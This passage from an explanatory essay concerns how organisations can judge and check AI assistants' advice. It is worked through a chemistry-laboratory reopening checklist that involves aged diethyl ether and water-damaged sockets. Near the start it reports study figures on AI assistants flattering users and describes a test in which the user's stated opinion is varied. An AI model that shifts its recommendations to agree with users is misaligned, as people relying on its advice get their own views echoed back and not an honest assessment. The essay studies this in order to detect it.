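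Willison quotes figures on flattery from Anthropic's study of people who ask Claude for personal guidance. Anthropic found flattery in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and described these two subjects as exceptions. Neither rate can be applied to board papers or hazard lists. But in both subjects an assistant can easily agree with the user because nobody can look up the right answer, and the same is true of many questions about strategy.

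An organisation can test for flattery by giving the assistant the same facts in two separate conversations. In one, the user writes "We think the sealer is ready to restart", and in the other, "We think the sealer should stay off". If the recommendation changes with the opinion, the assistant is probably following the user. The team should repeat each version several times, because answers also vary by chance.

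### A checklist for reopening a laboratory

Suppose a university chemistry laboratory has been shut for ten weeks and the research group wants to return on Monday. The laboratory manager asks an assistant for a safety checklist.

One reply lists twelve sensible items, including testing the fume cupboards, flushing the eyewash, checking the fire extinguishers and inspecting all chemicals for leaks and expiry dates. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people draw conclusions from what a conversation leaves unsaid, and a list given without comment suggests that it is complete.

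A better reply might contain the following:

| Part of the reply | What it contains |
|---|---|
| First question | Why did the laboratory close, and who has confirmed that the cause is fixed? |
| Second question | Which chemicals stayed in the room, and how long have they been open? |
| Generic items | Fume cupboards, eyewash, extinguishers and so on, marked as applying to almost any laboratory and not checked against this one |
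| What the assistant cannot know | Whether anyone has moved or disconnected equipment, and whether there are unlabelled containers. The people who worked there last should be asked. |
| Approval | Usually the head of department or someone they have appointed, with advice from the safety office. The manager should confirm who it is here, and whether an outside authority must also agree. |

The manager answers that a pipe burst on the floor above and a plumber has repaired it. Water ran down the wall behind the benches, but nobody has tested the sockets there. The solvent cupboard contains two bottles of diethyl ether opened in the spring.

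Both answers change the plan. The electrician now has to come before anyone switches on the equipment. Ether can form explosive peroxides in storage, and unscrewing the cap of an old bottle can set them off. The first reply's instruction to inspect all chemicals might have led somebody to pick one up and open it. Under the revised list, everyone leaves both bottles alone until the safety office has dealt with them.

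The two questions are worth asking because the answers could change what people do, or whether they reopen at all. A question about how many people use the room might only change the number of safety glasses. The note on unlabelled containers also gives somebody a specific task, which a general warning that the list may be incomplete would not.

The assistant should not end by telling the group that it is ready to reopen. The assistant has not seen the room, and whoever approves the reopening also has to consider people outside the conversation, such as a cleaner who comes in on Sunday night. OpenAI's value of care covers them too, because it extends to anyone who uses or relies on the model's work.

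A team can put the five parts of the reply into a standing instruction rather than rely on the assistant to answer this way unprompted. In Okumura's experiment, one added sentence restored most of the missing warnings. That sentence was about cause and effect, however, so the team should test its own instruction on a past reopening and see whether the assistant asks about what went wrong that time.

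### The cost of questions and caveats

An assistant that asks fifteen questions before giving any help is worse than a printed checklist. Whether two questions are worth asking depends on how often the answers matter. If answering them takes the laboratory manager five minutes and saves the group an eight-hour day in one reopening out of 50, they save an average of almost ten minutes per reopening for the five spent. That calculation leaves out injuries, which are the main reason for asking. For a routine email, the answers would hardly ever matter, so the assistant should write the email without asking.

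The assistant can also give the generic list before it has the answers, with the two questions above it and a note that the answers may change the order. This suits a manager who needs to book an electrician today. But a manager who has the list may never answer the questions, so for dangerous work it is safer to make the assistant wait for the answers.

People learn to skip warnings. A notice that AI can make mistakes appears under both good and bad answers, so it doesn't help anyone tell them apart. A specific warning about the ether, placed beside the item on chemicals, has a better chance of being heeded because it names a bottle and an action. A question is even harder to ignore because people have to produce an answer themselves. Having them decide before they see the AI's advice helps for much the same reason.

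A tired manager can type "all fine" to get past any question. The organisation can find out how often this happens by checking a sample of answers against the actual conditions in the room. It can also count how many of the marked items led to action. If a warning has appeared on fifty checklists and never changed a plan, people are probably learning from it to ignore the other warnings, and the team should consider removing it unless it guards against something rare and severe.

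### When the model knows more than the person checking it

A stronger model may deserve more trust than the person who reviews its work. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, when people were worse at a task than the AI, the two together tended to do worse than the AI alone. A laboratory manager who deletes the assistant's warning about ether because it sounds alarmist makes the result worse in the same way.

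But the manager is still a better source than the assistant on facts about the site, such as what is in the cupboard. An organisation can allow for this by deciding in advance which kinds of question the assistant usually gets right. It can require a written reason for overruling the assistant's advice on those questions, and evidence before anyone accepts its advice on questions about the site.

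OpenAI's Spec does not let a capable model take over. It requires GPT to treat its judgement as fallible even when it is confident, and not to put it above the legitimate decisions of the people responsible for overseeing AI. Mowshowitz sums up the company's wider position as letting the model warn people that they are making a mistake, then letting them make it. The drawback is that people can go ahead with a mistake even when the model has correctly warned them about it.

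One argument for accepting that drawback is that a widely used model with a mistaken belief about solvents could endanger every laboratory that consults it, while a manager with the same belief endangers only one. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that shared weaknesses can spread failures when many organisations use the same system. Local checks by people who know different things make it less likely that all of those organisations will fail together.

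People stop checking some tools, often with good reason. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of calculators, which are highly reliable, do one narrow job and usually cause little harm when they fail. An assistant could earn similar trust on a narrow question, such as how long a solvent may stay on the shelf. A laboratory could compare the assistant's last hundred answers with the safety office's own before it stops checking them, and look closely at any that would have kept a dangerous bottle on the shelf.
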